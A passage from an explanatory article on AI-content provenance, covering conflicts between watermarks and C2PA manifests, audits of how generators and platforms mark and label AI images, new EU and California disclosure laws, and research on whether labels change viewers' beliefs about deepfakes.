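In March 2026, Nemecek and colleagues showed that a file's watermark and its C2PA manifest can also contradict each other. They took AI-generated images with an invisible watermark and signed them with a manifest that mentioned only an edit in a photo program. C2PA's rules allow this because they do not require a signer to disclose that an image came from AI. A manifest check found a valid record of human editing, while a watermark check identified the image as AI-generated. Both checks worked correctly, so a reader who saw only one result would not have known about the conflict.

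The researchers signed these files with a certificate they made themselves, so a validator that accepts only signers on C2PA's trust list would not have trusted them. To pass that check, a forger would need a trusted program that lets them omit the file's AI origin. This is an obstacle, but a smaller one than breaking the cryptography.

Microsoft's procedure would not catch the contradiction. It checks the manifest first and skips the watermark if the manifest is valid and the hash matches. The list of 60 combinations, which Young says is not exhaustive, does not include a file with a valid manifest and a watermark that points to a different record. Linking the two methods helps when one signal is missing, but a validator also has to compare them when both are present.

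Nemecek and colleagues built a check that reads both the watermark and the manifest and raises a warning if the watermark indicates AI but the manifest does not. It sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including the compressed and cropped ones. However, a validator can make the comparison only if it has access to the watermark detector, which companies have good reason to restrict. A forger can also avoid the warning by removing the watermark first, because the file then has a valid manifest and no AI watermark, just like a genuine photograph.

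## Do the marks reach viewers, and would a label stop the harm?

Even without tampering, a mark reaches viewers only if the generator adds it and the platform keeps and displays it. Journalists have tested both steps since 2025 and found frequent failures.

### Which generators add marks?

Most of the largest AI companies now mark their images. Google's partners on SynthID include Apple, Nvidia, OpenAI, the voice company ElevenLabs and the South Korean internet company Kakao (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). In August 2026 Anthropic began marking the text and image files that its Claude models produce (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*), but this matters little for deepfakes because Claude does not generate photorealistic images or video.

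Some companies that promote the standard apply it unevenly. In March 2026 Meta, a member of C2PA's steering committee, did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos made on meta.ai, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Meta instead used an older metadata field maintained by IPTC, a news-industry body. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that Instagram recognized some of these images as AI-generated but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

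Checking a file is also harder than the companies' promises suggest. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and WITNESS looked for public detectors from thirteen companies, including Google, Midjourney, TikTok and the maker of Grok. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven had no dedicated detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognized every test image from the company's own generator. Google once limited SynthID checks to trusted testers, but the Ukrainian news site Korrespondent.net reports that it has since opened a free public checker for images, video and audio.

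Someone who runs a generator at home can avoid these marks. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model, so anyone can download it and run it without the developer's servers. The user can then delete the step that adds a watermark such as SynthID, or the step that signs a manifest. Young states that malicious content from open-source models will not carry these disclosures. A developer can still turn marking on by default, which will label content from people who never change the settings, but those people rarely set out to deceive.

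### What platforms do with the marks

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes an October 2025 test in which the newspaper made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that it carried a Content Credential identifying it as AI-generated. The Post then uploaded the clip to eight major platforms with their default settings, and all eight removed the credential. Only YouTube gave users any notice, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description they had to click to see. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the largest platforms, are on C2PA's steering committee.

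One clip can't establish a failure rate, but Indicator ran a larger test the same month, with 516 posts of AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labeled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 percent. TikTok labeled only videos from its own AI tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

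Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest now labeled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled only 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that did not improve. The results depended partly on which device uploaded the file. However, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything from OpenAI, which suggests the system can work when a generator marks its files consistently and a platform looks for the marks.

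These audits measured easy cases, because the files came from well-known companies and the testers did not try to hide their origin. Files from a forger would presumably have done worse. Both audits also predate the laws that took effect in August 2026, so the rates may have risen since.

A platform can also read a mark without showing it to viewers. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Platforms that earn money from engagement may have a commercial reason to keep labels discreet. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that engagement falls significantly once people know that media is AI-generated, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

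### Can a missing credential become a warning?

Bores wanted people to distrust an image without a credential, much as they would distrust a banking site without HTTPS, the secure web protocol. Google's Chrome browser began marking every page without HTTPS as "Not secure" in July 2018. By then most of the pages people loaded in Chrome already used HTTPS, so the warning applied to a minority of them.

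Very few photographs carry C2PA data. Goedecke's *C2PA only works if everything is signed* cites figures from FotoForensics, a site where people upload pictures for analysis. About 600 of the 900,000 images it processes each year carry C2PA data, and nearly all of those are AI-generated. Users choose what to upload, so the sample isn't random, but even if the true share were a hundred times higher, it would be below 7 percent. Goedecke also notes that only one phone, Google's Pixel 10, signed photographs by default. Apple's newer system requires the photographer to opt in.

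Some invented figures show why coverage of genuine pictures matters. Suppose a person's feed contains 1,000 images, of which 100 are fake. Of the 900 genuine images, 45 carry a credential from a camera or a publisher. If 60 of the fakes keep an AI mark, 40 fakes and 855 genuine images are unmarked, so 4.5 percent of the unmarked images are fake. If only 10 fakes keep a mark, 90 of the 945 unmarked images are fake, or 9.5 percent, which is barely below the 10 percent in the whole feed.

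In the first case, an unmarked image is less than half as likely to be fake as an image picked at random, and in the second it is only slightly less likely. Marking more fakes makes the unmarked ones look safer, even though they come disproportionately from people who deliberately avoided a mark.

Now suppose that 855 of the 900 genuine images carry credentials and 90 fakes still have no mark. The number of unmarked images falls to 135, and two-thirds of them are fake. A missing credential is now a good reason to suspect an image, but viewers would also suspect the 45 genuine ones. Some of those may come from people with old phones or witnesses who removed the credential for their own safety. Gillmor and Stanley's objection therefore grows stronger as more genuine images carry credentials.

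HTTPS also had an easier path to near-universal coverage than C2PA does. The owner of an old website can add HTTPS at any time, but nobody can add a capture-time signature to a photograph taken in 2015. A C2PA manifest also has to survive screenshots and reposts, whereas HTTPS only has to protect a connection to a server. The manifest adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, which is a significant storage cost for a large platform. Goedecke still thinks near-universal signing is realistic, but expects it to take many years and more regulation.

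### What the new laws require

The European Union and California have both replaced the voluntary promises of 2023 with legal duties. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Companies that provide generators must mark their output in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. Organizations that use the generators ("deployers") must label deepfakes. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026, to comply with the marking rule, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is higher.

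The code is voluntary and sets out one accepted way to comply. On November 18, 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs had signed the section for generators. Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney, TikTok and Elon Musk's xAI were not on the list. They must still obey the Act and demonstrate compliance in some other way.

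Article 50 has two gaps that matter for deepfakes. First, its marking and labeling duties fall on providers and deployers, so it doesn't require a platform that only carries someone else's video to display the mark. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires large platforms to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission's election guidance under that law recommends provenance. Second, the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate therefore has no labeling duty under Article 50, though other laws may well apply.

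California goes further, because its AI Transparency Act covers the whole chain. Since August 2, 2026, generators have had to embed hidden marks in images, video and audio, and offer a free checking tool. At first the law applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that an amendment, SB 1000, removed this threshold on September 30. The amendment also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label, but kept the requirement for hidden marks.

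From January 1, 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data in a widely adopted format and, where technically feasible, preserve it. They must also tell users when reliable data indicate that a file came from AI or a camera. According to the National Law Review, these duties apply to platforms with more than two million monthly users, including messaging services and search engines. CalMatters reports that another 2026 bill, AB 2713, proposed revising them. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), camera and phone makers have until January 1, 2028, to let users, by default, include provenance data in what they record.

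California also tries to regulate open-weight models. From January 2027, a website that offers models for download may not knowingly host one that does not add the required marks. If a company learns that a licensee has altered its model to remove the marking, it has 72 hours to end the license or notify the licensee. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the model or stop using it. But the company has no duty to look for these changes, and the rule for websites does not cover copies people have already downloaded.

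The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. If a court counted one violation a day, a platform that ignored a duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million. That is negligible for Meta or Google, although a court might count violations differently.

Microsoft's researchers object that legislators have asked for things engineers cannot deliver. California's law requires hidden marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but Young says skilled attackers can remove even the best ones. The law adds the qualifier "to the extent technically feasible", so the requirement may be vague rather than impossible. SB 1000 kept this standard, even though the bill's findings describe provenance technology as "still developing".

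Young's other objection seems more serious in practice. A rule that makes platforms display any provenance data in a widely adopted format could cover old, unsigned metadata that anyone can edit. A forger could then write "taken by a camera" into a fake's metadata, and the platform would show this to millions of people. California limits the duty to data that "reliably" indicate a file's origin, so the risk there depends largely on how regulators and platforms interpret that word.

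### Do labels change what people believe?

Research by Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labels are effective at telling people a video is fake, according to The Washington Post. But a video may still influence people who know it is fake.

In three experiments for *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, the psychologists Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or another wrong, and warned some of them that the video was fake. The warnings did not eliminate the video's influence. Even participants who believed the warning tended to rely on the confession when they judged whether the person was guilty. Participants did not know the people in the videos and had little other information about them, so the effect may be weaker for a famous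 politician about whom voters already have firm opinions.

Labels can also change how people judge unlabelled items. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed news headlines to 5,271 people and, for all but a control group, attached fact-checkers' warnings to some of the false ones. The warnings modestly reduced belief in those headlines, but people who saw warnings rated the remaining false headlines as more accurate than the control group did. Some participants evidently took the missing warning to mean that a headline had passed a check.

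That experiment used written headlines and verdicts about truth, whereas an AI label describes only how a file was made, so the size of the effect could differ a lot for deepfakes. The logic is the same, though, as in the invented feed above, where marking more fakes made the unmarked images safer on average. In a follow-up experiment on sharing, Pennycook and colleagues also attached "verified" marks to some true headlines, and the effect disappeared. This is a good argument for signing genuine footage as well as marking AI output, because viewers then have less reason to treat a missing mark as approval.

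### Different harms need different remedies

An analysis of *SB 1000* (2026) by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions nonconsensual deepfake pornography, scams and targeted political disinformation as harms of unmarked AI content. A label is much more likely to prevent some of these harms than others.

The promoters mostly had political deception in mind. A label can help when someone makes a fake with a popular tool, perhaps as a joke, and others share it in good faith. The maker had no reason to remove the mark, and many of the people sharing the fake would rather not spread one. But a hostile government can avoid the label by using an open-weight model. Even a correctly labeled attack video might damage its target if the Bristol results carry over to politics.

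Fraud often happens live. A caller who sounds like an employee's boss asks for an urgent transfer, and the employee has no file to put through a validator. Young warns that AI can now imitate a person's voice and face in real time. A voice generator could watermark its speech, but the phone company or video service would have to detect the mark and interrupt the call in time, and a fraudster could choose a generator that adds none. Verifying the caller's identity is more useful than checking the audio. The employee can hang up and dial the boss's known number, and a company can require a second approval for large payments.

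Sexual deepfakes, as Bores conceded, do harm even when they fool nobody. A girl whose classmates pass around a fake nude of her needs generators to refuse such requests and platforms to take the images down. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Provenance tools can still help a little. A watermark may show investigators which service made the image, and a platform can use a fingerprint to block new uploads of a picture it has already removed.

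The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Early in the war between Israel and Hamas, a photograph of a charred body spread on social media, and some observers called it AI-generated. Several experts thought it was probably real, but by then the doubts were widespread, according to The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026). Marking AI output would have done almost nothing to help show that the photograph was real, since a check finds no mark on either a genuine picture or an unmarked fake.

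A signature made at capture could have helped, and credentials are most likely to work in cases like this. The person who holds the evidence wants the credential to survive and can keep the original file, so it does not matter if platforms strip credentials from copies. It also does not matter how many other photographs carry credentials. Young considers a digital signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against a claim that real media is fake. Someone determined to deny the evidence can still say that the photographer staged the scene or that the camera signed a forgery, and the Nikon case would give the second claim some support.

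Broadcasters have begun to think about credentials in this way. The Japanese technology outlet ITmedia (2026) reported on a provenance summit in Tokyo that October, drawing on the experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster with wartime disinformation. According to ITmedia, people once expected C2PA signatures to help expose fakes, but the practical problem now is how to sign what is real.

For Content Credentials to reach viewers, a television station has to keep the signature intact from camera to screen. Sony released the first camcorder with C2PA support in 2025, and Adobe's Premiere editing software can handle the credentials, but the specialized editing programs that many newsrooms use cannot. Video servers and broadcast encoders need to support them too. ITmedia advises stations to sign at capture under the organization's own identity, require C2PA support when they buy equipment, and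 measure how many credentials survive their own production process.
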